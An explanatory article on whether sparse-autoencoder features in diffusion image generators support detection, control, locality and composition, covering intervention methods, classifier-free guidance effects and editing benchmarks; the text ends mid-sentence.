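# Whether interpretable discrete features allow composition and targeted intervention in image generators

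## What are discrete features, and what would composing or intervening on them mean?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. In doing so it computes many numbers, called activations, which people can't interpret by looking at them directly. Researchers can rewrite these activations as a few features selected from a long numbered list. Each feature is a learned element of the generator's internal activity, and ideally it matches one visual property, such as a hat or a painting style. If the match is good, a person should be able to change one thing in a picture by changing one feature, which is called intervention. They should also be able to combine the features of separate concepts, which is called composition, to get pictures of combinations that were not in the training data.

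### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most strong generators today are diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from images. The standard recipe goes back to *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). Training starts from a real image x₀ and a sample ε of random noise. A simple rule, which *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (2024) states in its review of the method, mixes the two:

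xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here aₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the step number t grows. At aₜ = 0.81, the image has weight 0.9 in the mixture and the noise has weight of about 0.44. At aₜ = 0.01, the image has weight 0.1 and the noise about 0.995, and a person would see only static. The network receives the mixture and the step number and predicts the noise.

Generation runs the other way, starting from pure noise. At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise in its input, the sampling procedure removes part of that noise, and the slightly cleaner result goes back into the network. In the original procedure, as *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) explains, every step except the last also adds a little fresh noise. The same prompt gives different pictures from different starting noise, so experimenters keep both fixed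 when they change a feature. Any difference in the picture then comes from that change.

In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) ran the denoising process on a compressed version of the image instead of on its pixels, which reduced the computation required. A separate network then expands the result into pixels. They also gave the denoising network cross-attention, an operation that lets each position in the image draw information from the prompt.

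The prompt arrives there as a set of vectors from a text encoder. In early systems such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, the encoder was CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, called embeddings. Because pictures and texts share one space, researchers also use CLIP to measure how well a picture fits a sentence, with closer embeddings indicating a better fit. Newer generators often use a full language model to encode the prompt instead, according to *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

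Two designs for the denoising network are common. A U-Net shrinks the image grid in stages, processes the small version and enlarges it again, with shortcuts between the two halves. A diffusion transformer cuts the compressed image into patches and processes them as a sequence, as a language model does with words. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) showed that a transformer could replace the U-Net, and Zeng and colleagues report that most leading systems now use diffusion transformers. Developers mostly train these systems with flow matching, which is closely related to the recipe above. In flow matching, the network predicts a direction of travel between noise and image.

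In both designs, each layer of the network holds one vector of numbers for each position in the picture. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied SDXL Turbo, a U-Net generator that needs only one to four denoising steps. At the layers they chose, the grid measures 16 by 16 and each vector has 1,280 entries, so a single denoising step yields 256 vectors per layer.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

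The individual entries of such a vector, called neurons, are often hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) tested how interpretable neurons are in FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters. A vision-language model wrote an explanation of a neuron based on the images that activated it most, then judged, image by image, whether the explanation applied. Neurons generally scored below the learned features described in the next part, though a few scored extremely well.

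The usual explanation is superposition. A network can assign a visual property to a direction in the vector space, meaning a pattern across many neurons, instead of to a single neuron. A space of 1,280 dimensions has only 1,280 directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Surkov and colleagues cite a mathematical bound: d dimensions contain at least exp(dε²/8) directions of unit length such that no two have a dot product above ε. For d = 1,280 and ε = 0.3, this comes to about 1.8 million. Overlapping directions interfere with one another when too many are active at once, so the arrangement works well only if each position in a picture needs few of them.

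### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It has nothing to do with the network that compresses images for the generator. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer vector z, nearly all zeros, and its decoder rebuilds h from z. In the version that Surkov and colleagues used, the encoder is

z = ReLU(TopK(E(h − b) + c))

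and the decoder is

h′ = Dz + b = b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ

Training sets the matrices E and D and the vectors b and c. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative entry to zero. The columns f₁ to fₙ of D are the decoder directions, one for each feature, and the learned features together form the dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction loss ‖h − h′‖², the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one, over many activation vectors (384 million per layer for SDXL Turbo). Some other autoencoders replace TopK with a penalty on the sum of the entries of z, which also pushes most of them to zero.

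To illustrate the arithmetic with made-up numbers, suppose activation vectors have three entries, the dictionary has five features, k is 2, b and c are zero, and the encoder takes the dot product of h with each decoder direction. Let h = (3.0, 1.3, 1.5).

| Index | Property | Decoder direction | Dot product with h | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hat | (1, 0, 0) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | red | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.98 | 1.98 |
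| 3 | stripes | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 4 | fur | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.76 | 0 |
| 5 | snow | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 0.60 | 0 |

The three opaque numbers are now two readable entries, index 1 with coefficient 3.00 and index 2 with coefficient 1.98. The decoder rebuilds (3.00, 1.19, 1.58) from them, with a squared error of about 0.02. The 0.60 beside "snow" is only interference, caused by the overlap between directions 5 and 1, and TopK discards it. The middle entry of h is a polysemantic neuron. It rises with red, stripes and fur, so nobody could name it by looking at it alone.

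Features are discrete in that each has its own index, with nothing between feature 1 and feature 2. Their coefficients are continuous, so the coefficient for "hat" might be 3.00 in one picture and 0.40 in another. Describing a feature as switched on or off is therefore shorthand, because anyone who intervenes has to choose a coefficient as well as a feature.

Real reconstructions are rougher than this one. With 5,120 features and k = 10, the SDXL Turbo autoencoders captured between 59 and 74 percent of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer. A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a useful dictionary. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 SAEs on two diffusion transformers. One explained 99.97 percent of the variance, yet only 1.5 percent of its features had been active over the last 256,000 training vectors. In FLUX.1, Shabalin and colleagues found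 that more than 99 percent of features stayed dead until they rescaled the activations before training. Most of the variance in FLUX.1's activations lies in a small number of dimensions, so an autoencoder can reconstruct the activations well with a handful of features and leave the rest unused.

### Where discrete features come from

SAEs of this kind learn their features after the generator has been trained. No one chooses the features in advance, so a person or a model has to interpret each one from the image patches that activate it most. A concept may be split across several features or have no feature at all.

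Researchers can instead choose a list of concepts first and use labelled examples to tie particular features to them. *CASL* (2026) does this in two stages, first with an ordinary SAE and then with a learned linear map that aligns some of the SAE's features with concepts people have defined. Researchers then don't have to guess what those features mean, but the method needs labels and covers only the concepts on the list.

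Discrete image tokens are different again because they are part of the generator's design. A token is one symbol from a fixed vocabulary, and a sequence of tokens describes an image. The first DALL-E combined a learned visual vocabulary with a model that predicts token sequences, and more recent work on Discrete Latent Codes gives a diffusion model a token sequence as its input. A token is either present in the sequence or absent, with no coefficient to tune, so an edit means replacing one token with another.

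### Detection, control, locality and composition

Someone who labels a feature "hat" may be making any of four different claims. The weakest is detection, which means that the feature is active where a picture contains a hat and inactive elsewhere. Control means that adding the feature's decoder direction during generation produces a hat and subtracting it removes the hat. Locality means that the intervention changes nothing else. The face under the hat stays the same, for example, and any other difference counts as a side effect. Composition means that the hat feature can be combined with others, such as those for a dog and for watercolour, to produce a picture that shows all of them.

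None of these claims follows from the one before it. Detection and control use different parts of the autoencoder, since a row of the encoder matrix determines when a feature is active, while a column of the decoder matrix determines what an intervention writes into the generator. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs located objects reliably, but that intervening on the same features often pushed the generator into out-of-distribution activations, internal states unlike any it normally produces, and visibly damaged the picture. Control without locality is also common. When Xu and colleagues improved their method for choosing which feature to use, the intended change grew stronger for all 15 dictionaries they tried in each of three generator settings, but the unintended changes elsewhere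 in the picture did not consistently shrink.

Composing features can fail even when each feature works alone. Two decoder directions may overlap and interfere with each other when added together. The image may also contain every requested property but attach some to the wrong objects. Generating a red cube beside a blue sphere requires binding each color to its shape, because the list "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere" fits a blue cube beside a red sphere equally well. The most demanding form of composition combines features that never appeared together in training. It is also the hardest to check, because researchers have to know what the training data contained, and many generators learned from billions of internet images.

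Published tests do not always separate these claims. Surkov and colleagues use the terms sensitivity, specificity and causality, which correspond roughly to detection, locality and control, but their benchmark measures all three jointly. A good score is therefore evidence for the three together, while a poor one does not show which of them failed.

### Early experiments

The distinction between detection and control is older than diffusion models. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce an image in a single pass from a random vector. A GAN's generator is trained against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Bau and colleagues worked with the generator's own units, without a learned dictionary. To test detection, they compared the region where a unit was active with the region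 that a separate segmentation model labeled as an object, such as a table. To test control, they forced units to zero or to a high value and measured how much of the object vanished or appeared.

Objects usually depended on more than one unit, so "GAN Dissection" searched for sets of 20 among the 512 in a layer. In a GAN trained on conference rooms, switching off one such set removed most of the people, and other sets did the same for curtains and windows. Tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. The paper suggests that the network may be unable to leave out chairs because they are essential to a conference room. Forcing on door units in pictures of churches produced doors that matched the building in size, material and style, but produced nothing in the sky or on a tree. This is an early failure of composition, because whether the door units could add a door still depended on the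 surroundings.

Switching off units can also improve images. People picked out 20 units associated with visual glitches, and switching them off reduced a standard measure of distance from real images from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. But single units are limited as a vocabulary, because people often don't agree on what a unit represents. In the same work, between five and nine people described each of the 512 units in one layer, and at least half of the descriptions agreed on a word for only 201 units.

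In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (June 2024), Gytis Daujotas trained a sparse autoencoder on the CLIP embeddings of 1.4 million photographs. The autoencoder had 163,840 features, of which about 58,000 were ever active, and it explained 88 percent of the variance. Daujotas then edited embeddings and generated images from them with Kandinsky 2.2, a diffusion model that accepts CLIP image embeddings as input. Before generating each image, Daujotas added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back to the embedding, because the images lost quality without it.

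Daujotas applied features one at a time to a standard template image, and in a random sample of 200, a human rater found that 88 percent clearly showed the intended change. This is good evidence of control, but it is limited because the strength was 7.5 times the largest activation that occurs in the data, and the rating did not count side effects. The evidence for composition is even weaker. Daujotas wrote that users could stack hundreds of edits, while one reader who tried about 15 to 20 features commented that this way of steering tends to break the model quickly. Neither reported measurements to support this.

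His features also describe a picture as a whole, because a CLIP image embedding is a single vector with no positions in it. Raising the "hat" feature cannot specify whose head the hat goes on. Surkov and colleagues trained their dictionaries inside the denoising network, where each of the 256 positions has its own vector, so one can intervene on just one part of the picture.

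## How is a feature turned on or off while an image is generated?

Turning a feature on or off requires choosing where in the generator to intervene, which feature to use, which part of the image to change and how strong to make the change. The generator then runs again with the same prompt and starting noise, and a few lines of code alter the activation at the chosen point before it passes to the next layer, without changing the model's weights.

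### Choosing the place in the model

The earliest place to act is the text encoder. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, trained SAEs on the vectors that a text encoder computes for a prompt. To steer toward a concept, they run its name through the same encoder, convert the result into SAE coefficients z_C, and add the decoded features to the vectors x of the actual prompt:

x_new = x + D(λ · z_C)

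A positive λ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. The user only has to name the concept. Many generators share a handful of text encoders, so one SAE can work with several generators.

The drawback is that these vectors belong to words, so an edit can't target one place in the picture. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) intervenes in the ninth layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, where each prompt has 77 slots with one vector each. An edit there can target a single slot, but cross-attention lets every image position draw on the altered vector. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) uses an even coarser unit, the whole prompt embedding of Stable Diffusion 3.5, which contains about 1.3 million numbers. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational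 Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, also steer through the text encoder and describe this as a semantic-level complement to work inside the U-Net.

Daujotas edited image embeddings for Kandinsky 2.2. An image embedding can hold visual details that nobody put into words, but an edit to it cannot target a specific word in the prompt or a specific position in the image.

Inside the denoising network, the vector at each image position is known as the residual stream, because each block reads it, computes an update and adds the update to what was there:

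output = input + update

Surkov and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the updates of four blocks in SDXL Turbo, while Xu and colleagues trained theirs on the residual stream after a chosen block. A given push has the same effect in either place, because input + (update + push) equals (input + update) + push. A dictionary of updates makes it easier to tell which block does what, because it covers only one block's contribution, whereas a dictionary of the residual stream also covers everything earlier blocks have added.

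Surkov and colleagues looked for a promising block by switching blocks off one at a time and checking what was missing from the images. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, did the same for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and chose one block for removing objects and the one after it for removing styles.

Acting at one position does not confine the effect to that position, because later attention layers pass information between positions. Surkov and colleagues amplified features in proportion to how active they already were and measured how far the pixel colors moved, on a scale that ends at 765. With a multiplier of 5, features in a late block moved colors by 68.6 on average where they were active and by 21.9 where they were not. In an early block the averages were 101.4 and 78.7, so the change spread over most of the picture. (The table's heading gives the two regions in the opposite order, but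 the accompanying text says that the late block acts more strongly inside the active region.)

### Choosing the feature

A dictionary may hold 20,000 features, and the one that is most active in pictures of hats may simply be active in all pictures. Cywiński and Deja therefore compare two sets of activations, one from generations with the concept and one from generations without it. Let μᵢ be the mean coefficient of feature i over a set. The score is

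score(i) = μᵢ(with) / Σⱼ μⱼ(with) − μᵢ(without) / Σⱼ μⱼ(without)

Each fraction is the feature's share of all the activity in its set. The published formula also adds a tiny constant to each denominator to prevent division by zero. A high score means the feature accounts for a much larger share when the concept is present.

To see why the division matters, suppose the pictures with hats are busier, so the mean coefficients of all features add up to 20 with hats and 10 without.

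| Feature | Mean with hats | Mean without | Plain difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hat | 1.6 | 0.05 | 1.55 | 0.080 − 0.005 = 0.075 |
| fine detail | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.200 − 0.200 = 0 |

Ranking by the plain difference would select "fine detail", which is unrelated to hats. But "fine detail" has the same share of the activity in both sets, so its score is zero.

Cywiński and Deja compute the score at each denoising step and keep the features above a very high percentile. For styles, the cutoff leaves one feature out of 20,480 at each step, and for objects they use 1.9 features on average. Surkov and colleagues apply nearly the same formula to just two images, such as a pig and a bunny generated from the same noise, and average the coefficients over the region each animal occupies. Their method requires an image that already shows the desired result.

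Xu and colleagues avoid this requirement by searching with text. For each feature, they collect the 64 image patches that activate it most, at most one per picture, and embed them with SigLIP 2, a pair of image and text networks similar to CLIP. The average of these embeddings, weighted by activation, represents the feature, and a query such as "red dress" retrieves the feature whose average is closest. This query may retrieve a feature for dresses rather than for redness, so their improved version first subtracts the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress", which leaves mostly the redness.

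Kim and Ghadiyaram add to the prompt all the features the SAE extracts from the concept's name, in the same proportions, rather than selecting individual features. This is convenient but makes it harder to attribute a result to any one feature.

All of these methods select for detection, and only the intervention itself tests control.

### Choosing where in the picture to act

A spatial mask assigns 1 to the positions that should receive the change and 0 to the rest. Surkov and colleagues built an editor in which the user paints the mask with a brush. Xu and colleagues first generate the picture without intervention, use a segmentation model to outline the object, and transfer the outline to the generator's grid. They keep that mask fixed while varying the strength of the change.

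The feature's own activity can also supply the mask. Cassano and colleagues mark a position when at least one of the selected features exceeds its average over a validation set. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (*From Activation to Intervention*, 2026) keep the smallest set of positions that accounts for 80 percent of a feature's total activation, with a minimum of four. (They edit the patch vectors of an image-recognition network and use a separate decoder to turn them back into a picture, rather than using a text-to-image generator.) These masks are suited to removing objects because they cover the object wherever it appears. They can't locate where to add a hat to a bare head, because the hat feature is inactive there, so someone has to supply the location.

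The grid limits how fine a mask can be. SDXL Turbo's 16 by 16 grid covers a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, so each position covers a square 32 pixels wide. One of the diffusion transformers that Xu and colleagues studied has a 64 by 64 grid for a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so each square is 16 pixels wide, which may still be larger than a detail such as an earring.

### Three ways to write the change

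The simplest update adds the decoder direction to the activation. If h is the original vector at some position, g the edited one, m the mask value there and s the strength, then

g = h + m · s · fᵢ

A positive s turns the feature on and a negative s turns it down. The rule doesn't use the encoder, so it works equally well where the feature was inactive. But a fixed s makes the same change regardless of how active the feature was. Subtracting 3 units reduces a coefficient of 3.00 to exactly zero, but it reduces a coefficient of 0.40 to about −2.60, and the SAE's encoder never produces negative values.

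Another option is to edit the list of coefficients. The encoder computes z₁ to zₙ, the experimenter multiplies zᵢ by a factor γ, and the decoder's output replaces the activation. With γ = 0 the feature disappears, and with γ = 2 it doubles. At a position inside the mask, the new vector is

g = b + z₁f₁ + … + γzᵢfᵢ + … + zₙfₙ

This equals the ordinary reconstruction h′ plus (γ − 1)zᵢfᵢ. The reconstruction is never perfect, so let e = h − h′ be its error. Substituting h′ = h − e gives

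g = h − e + (γ − 1)zᵢfᵢ

The edit therefore changes the feature and also discards e, the part of the activation that the dictionary did not capture. Even at γ = 1, which leaves every feature unchanged, the generator receives h − e instead of h.

Surkov and colleagues measured how this loss changes a picture. They replaced only one block's updates at a time with their reconstructions, using the 5,120-feature dictionaries with k = 10. Colors changed by an average of 40 to 65, depending on the block, on the same scale up to 765. The researchers call these deviations minor, but they added directions to the original activations so that reconstruction errors would not affect their results.

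The remedy is to compute e before the edit and add it back afterward:

g = [h − e + (γ − 1)zᵢfᵢ] + e = h + (γ − 1)zᵢfᵢ

The error and all the unchanged features cancel, leaving the additive rule with s = (γ − 1)zᵢ, so the strength at each position is proportional to how active the feature already was there. Gu and colleagues derive the same expression, and Xu and colleagues use this form to suppress styles. The cancellation works because the decoder is linear. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* also relies on this linearity to convert changes in text features directly into changes in the text encoder's vectors.

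The small dictionary from the previous section illustrates the difference. In that example, h was (3.0, 1.3, 1.5), and the coefficients were 3.00 for "hat" and 1.98 for "red". The reconstruction was (3.00, 1.19, 1.58), so e is about (0, 0.11, −0.08). The last column shows the result of removing "red".

| Update | Edited vector inside the mask | With no change to the feature | Where the feature is inactive | "Red" removed |
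|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a direction | h + s·fᵢ | h | can introduce it | (3.00, 0.11, −0.08) with s = −1.98 |
| Rescale and replace | h − e + (γ − 1)zᵢfᵢ | h − e | cannot introduce it, and loses e | (3.00, 0, 0) |
| Rescale and keep the error | h + (γ − 1)zᵢfᵢ | h | leaves h as it was | (3.00, 0.11, −0.08) |

Of these rules, only the additive one can add something new to the picture. Rescaling with the error kept has an advantage for weakening something already there, because it removes more where the feature is more active. Replacing the activation with the decoded result loses information with no compensating benefit.

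Which update a published method used therefore matters, but the literature is not always clear about it. Cywiński and Deja write that their method preserves the error term, whereas Cassano and colleagues describe the same method as replacing the activation with its reconstruction. The published pseudocode does not resolve the disagreement, because its formula as printed must contain a mistake. It adds back the difference between two lists of 20,480 coefficients, which cannot be added to an activation vector with 1,280 entries.

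### Setting the strength

The effect of a given strength s depends on how long the activation vectors are. Researchers normally scale decoder directions to length 1, so s is the length of the vector being added. A strength of 15 may be overwhelming in one layer and negligible in another.

Xu and colleagues express the strength as a fraction ρ of a typical length R(t). To find R(t), they generate 200 pictures without intervening and take the root mean square of the vector lengths at the chosen block and denoising step. The update is then

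g = h + m · ρ · R(t) · fᵢ

Suppose the vector at some position has length 100, R(t) is also 100, and ρ is 0.15. The push along fᵢ is then 0.15 × 100 = 15 units inside the mask and zero outside it. This push is small compared with the whole vector, but it can be large compared with the vector's existing component along fᵢ. If that component was 4 units, it becomes 19. If fᵢ was at a right angle to the vector, the vector's length rises only to √(100² + 15²), or about 101.1, and the vector turns by about 8.5 degrees.

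Because R(t) is an average, every position inside the mask receives the same push. A shorter vector, of length 60, would also move by 15 units, a quarter of its length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), which studies language models, instead multiplies the strength by each vector's own length, so the same vector would move by only 9 units. It uses relative strengths because vector lengths vary considerably with depth and between model families.

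A third way to set the strength of an intervention is to scale it by the feature's usual level of activity. To turn style features on, Cywiński and Deja multiply each feature's direction by its mean coefficient on pictures in that style and by an adjustable number. To turn features off, they act only at positions where the coefficient exceeds its overall average, and multiply the coefficient by its mean on pictures with the concept and by a multiplier γ. For example, with γ = −20 and a mean of 0.5, a coefficient of 1.2 becomes −12. They used γ = −1 for every style and values from −1 to −30 for objects. Multipliers near −30 can damage the picture.

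Strengths from different papers are therefore hard to compare. In FLUX, Surkov and colleagues add the same direction after layer 18 and again after every later layer, so the total amount added is greater than the stated strength. There is also no one correct value within a single method. Xu and colleagues try ten values of ρ from 0.05 to 1.50 for each picture. In one of their examples, raising ρ from 0.15 to 0.30 made a dress no redder by their measure but nearly doubled the change outside the mask.

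### Running the generator again

The experimenter then generates the picture once without the intervention and once with it. Both runs must use the same prompt, starting noise and sampling settings, as well as the same fresh noise if the sampler adds any along the way. Xu and colleagues intervene at every denoising step, though an experimenter can also intervene at only some steps. In their style experiments, they add a third run with the intervention settings for a different style. If that run also removed the target style, the change could not be attributed to the chosen feature.

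Many generators add a complication called classifier-free guidance. At each denoising step, as *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) describes for Stable Diffusion, the network runs once with the prompt and once without it. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. If p is the prediction with the prompt, u the one without it and w the guidance scale, the sampler uses

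u + w(p − u)

At w = 1, this equals p. Larger values of w increase the prompt's influence on the image. Cywiński and Deja used w = 9 when they collected activations.

Now suppose that adding a feature shifts a prediction by some amount δ, and that the shift is the same in both passes. This is a simplification, since the network is not linear, but it shows what goes wrong:

| Where the feature goes | Change in the guided prediction | At w = 9 |
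|---|---|---|
| Added in both passes | δ + w(δ − δ) = δ | δ |
| Added only in the prompted pass | wδ | 9δ |
| Added in the prompted pass, subtracted in the other | −δ + w(δ + δ) = (2w − 1)δ | 17δ |

When the feature is added to both passes, it cancels out of the difference that guidance amplifies. Guidance then multiplies the prompt's contribution by nine but leaves the feature's at δ, and doubling the feature's strength raises the change only to 2δ.

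Surkov and colleagues ran into this problem with SDXL, the multi-step model from which SDXL Turbo was derived. When they added a feature for tiger texture in both passes at double strength, no texture appeared. Adding it only in the prompted pass worked, but they recommend also subtracting it in the unprompted pass, which worked best. Their evidence is a visual comparison, and these last two variants used the same nominal strength. By the arithmetic above, opposite signs nearly double the effective push at that strength, which may account for some of the advantage. SDXL Turbo runs without guidance by default, so the simple additive rule is enough.

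The effect of guidance on an edit depends on where the edit is made and how it changes the feature. An edit to the prompt's vectors reaches only the prompted pass, so guidance amplifies it. Cywiński and Deja apply their SAE in both passes, although they trained it only on activations from the prompted one. They rescale the feature's coefficient in each pass, so the two changes cancel only to the extent that the feature is equally active in both.

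## Does changing one feature change only what was intended?

Even when only the intervention could have caused the differences between two pictures, some of those differences may be side effects. Researchers therefore need one score for the intended change and another for all other changes. Most studies compute both automatically because a single comparison can involve thousands of images.

### Measuring the intended change and the side effects

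The usual measure of how much a picture has changed is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). Despite the name, it is a distance, so identical pictures score 0 and larger values mean larger differences. A network trained to recognize objects processes both pictures, and LPIPS compares the resulting activations. If u and v are the activation vectors of the two pictures at position p in layer l, each scaled to length 1, then

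LPIPS = Σₗ meanₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (uₗₚ − vₗₚ)‖²

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The weights wₗ are learned from people's judgments of which pictures look alike, so LPIPS tracks visible differences better than comparing raw pixels does.

To measure the intended change, researchers usually compare the picture with a sentence describing the desired result. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. These cosines fall in a narrow range. Surkov and colleagues measured an average of 0.12 between feature captions and random pictures, and 0.25 between the captions and pictures generated from those captions. A gain of a few hundredths can therefore be much of the gap between an unrelated picture and a good match.

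Neither score isolates side effects. LPIPS over a whole picture also counts the intended change. In a hypothetical example, an edit should turn a bunny into a pig, and the animal fills a quarter of the picture. One edit changes the animal by 0.6 and nothing else. Another changes the animal by only 0.3 and also changes the background by 0.1. The second edit is worse in both respects, but both average to an LPIPS of 0.15 over the picture, so only the text score can distinguish them.

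### Moving features between two generations

RIEBench, the representation-based image editing benchmark of Surkov and colleagues, uses this pair of scores. Each example has an original prompt and an edit prompt that differ in one visual respect, such as "bunny" versus "pig", and SDXL Turbo generates a picture from each using the same starting noise. A segmentation model outlines the bunny in one picture and the pig in the other. The experimenters then regenerate the original picture while adding the pig's most distinctive features where the pig stood and subtracting the bunny's where the bunny stood. A successful edit has high CLIP similarity to the edit prompt and low LPIPS distance from the original picture.

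The prompts come from PIEBench, an existing image-editing benchmark. For up to 50 examples of each edit type, the researchers checked by hand that both pictures showed what the prompts asked for and that the outlines covered the right things. The 296 examples they kept involve changing an object (36), adding one (27), deleting one (43), and changing content such as a facial expression (21), pose (20), color (30), material (26), background (46) or style (47). Because of this screening, the results describe cases the generator already handles well.

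Surkov and colleagues compared three things that one could move between the generations:

- SAE features, taken from dictionaries of 5,120 features at each of four blocks, with 160 active at each position.
- Neurons, of which each block has 51,200, ranked by how much they differed between the two pictures.
- The activations themselves, with no decomposition. This method adds the edit picture's activations inside one outline and subtracts the original picture's inside the other.

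The experiment varied the strength of each transfer and, for features and neurons, how many were transferred. At a given LPIPS distance, SAE features reached higher CLIP similarity than the alternatives for every edit type except deletion.

In one deletion example, a lion in a suit sits at a table with a laptop. Removing the laptop's features from its location often makes a laptop appear somewhere else. CLIP similarity is also poorly suited to scoring deletion, because a prompt rarely lists what a picture should lack. The edit prompt here describes a lion at a table without mentioning a laptop, and a picture with a laptop still fits that description. The score therefore depends little on whether the object was removed.

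Small differences on this benchmark may be noise, because each edit type has only 20 to 47 examples. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* used 290 of the prompt pairs to compare several SAE designs on Stable Diffusion 1.5. At equal image distortion, most differences in steering between the designs were within the 95 percent confidence intervals.

### What sparse features add to a direct transfer

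Moving the activations directly was also highly effective, and simple algebra explains why the two methods converge. Consider a position inside both outlines, with activation h₁ in the original generation and h₂ in the edit generation. Direct transfer at strength 1 gives

h₁ + h₂ − h₁ = h₂

which simply copies the other generation's activation. Now move every SAE feature instead. Writing each reconstruction as h − e, where e is its error, gives

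h₁ + (h₂ − e₂) − (h₁ − e₁) = h₂ + e₁ − e₂

Moving all the SAE's features therefore makes the same copy as direct transfer, with some error added. The SAE can help only when the experimenter moves some of the features and not others. Direct transfer also allows partial edits, but only by scaling everything at once, so a half-strength transfer moves the pig's color, snout and pose all by half. With an SAE, the experimenter can move the snout at full strength and leave the rest. The higher curves for SAE features are evidence that selecting features this way works better than uniform scaling.

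The benchmark's settings transfer up to 160 features, so its results don't show that changing one feature is enough. A group of features can succeed even if each has several effects, provided the unwanted ones partly cancel. The method also already needs the edit picture, so a user could copy activations from it without training an SAE. The practical case for features is stronger if a user can pick the right one from its index or description.

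### Testing single features

Surkov and colleagues also measured individual features in the earliest of their four blocks. GPT-4o wrote a caption for each feature from pictures that activated it to different degrees. To test whether a feature stands for one thing, they took ten pictures that strongly activated it and averaged the CLIP similarity between them. The average was 0.76 for SAE features and 0.65 for neurons, against 0.57 for random pictures and 0.89 for pictures from the same prompt.

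Detection was less reliable in the other direction. When pictures were generated from the 100 prompts closest to a feature's caption, the feature was active in at least one location in 60 percent of them on average, compared with 6 percent for a random baseline. This rate varied widely across features, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. Some of the misses may come from inaccurate captions or from pictures that did not follow their prompts.

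To test control, the researchers gave the generator an empty prompt, switched off all the other features at that block and turned on one feature at ten times its usual level. The resulting pictures had a similarity of 0.19 to the feature's caption, close to the 0.21 for pictures that naturally activate the feature. GPT-4o had not seen the intervention pictures when it wrote the captions, so this is good evidence that the features cause what they appear to represent. But an empty prompt leaves no face or background to preserve, so the test cannot measure locality.

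Many features may not match any category that people would name. Olson and colleagues trained SAEs on all 40 layers of DINOv2, an image-recognition network, and checked which features covered a whole category in WordNet, a hierarchy of English word meanings. Of 491,520 features, 479 covered more than 99 percent of a category, such as whales or woodwind instruments. None of the 61,440 original neurons and only 6 of 491,520 random directions did so. The test is strict, since a clear feature for stripes would fail it by responding to both zebras and shirts. Still, someone looking for a named concept cannot assume that an SAE has a feature for it.

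### Retrieving one feature from a text query

Xu and colleagues ran a larger test of single features, choosing each one with their text search, without a picture of the desired result. They used two fast diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, and SANA, a slower model used as the teacher when training SANA-Sprint.

The 150 SAE dictionaries cover two generators, five layers, three ways of enforcing sparsity and five ways of preparing the activations. Each has 18,432 features. A feature can be retrieved only if it is active in at least 64 of 10,000 pictures. In the 30 middle-layer dictionaries used for steering, only 41.3 percent of features met this condition. The number of retrievable features per dictionary ranged from 373 to 18,298.

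Much of this variation came from small training choices. The three sparsity methods were TopK; L1, which penalizes the sum of the coefficients; and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature and sets coefficients below it to zero. For L1 and JumpReLU, starting the SAE's bias at the average activation instead of at zero made 1.8 to 4.4 times as many features searchable and improved steering in 22 of 24 comparisons. TopK dictionaries already had thousands of searchable features. Beyond a certain number, more searchable features did not reliably improve steering. Among the 12 Nitro dictionaries with the most searchable features, those with more tended to steer worse.

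A dictionary's features can also look clear when only a few of them could be judged. At the median across generators and layers, JumpReLU dictionaries with a centered bias had slightly more consistent patches than their TopK counterparts, by the researchers' measure. But only 6.0 percent of the sampled JumpReLU features had enough pictures to be judged, compared with 75.3 percent for TopK.

The steering benchmark has 1,000 cases built from 100 target concepts, with twenty each for color, material, texture or pattern, local appearance (such as curly hair), and local state or geometry (such as an open umbrella). Each concept appears in ten contexts. The original prompt leaves the attribute unspecified in five contexts and specifies a competing one in the other five. For the query "rose in full bloom", for example, one prompt describes a rose in a garden and its counterpart describes a closed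 rosebud in the same garden.

Unlike RIEBench, this benchmark separates the target region from the rest of the picture. The target gain is the increase in similarity between the query and a crop around the object, as measured by SigLIP 2:

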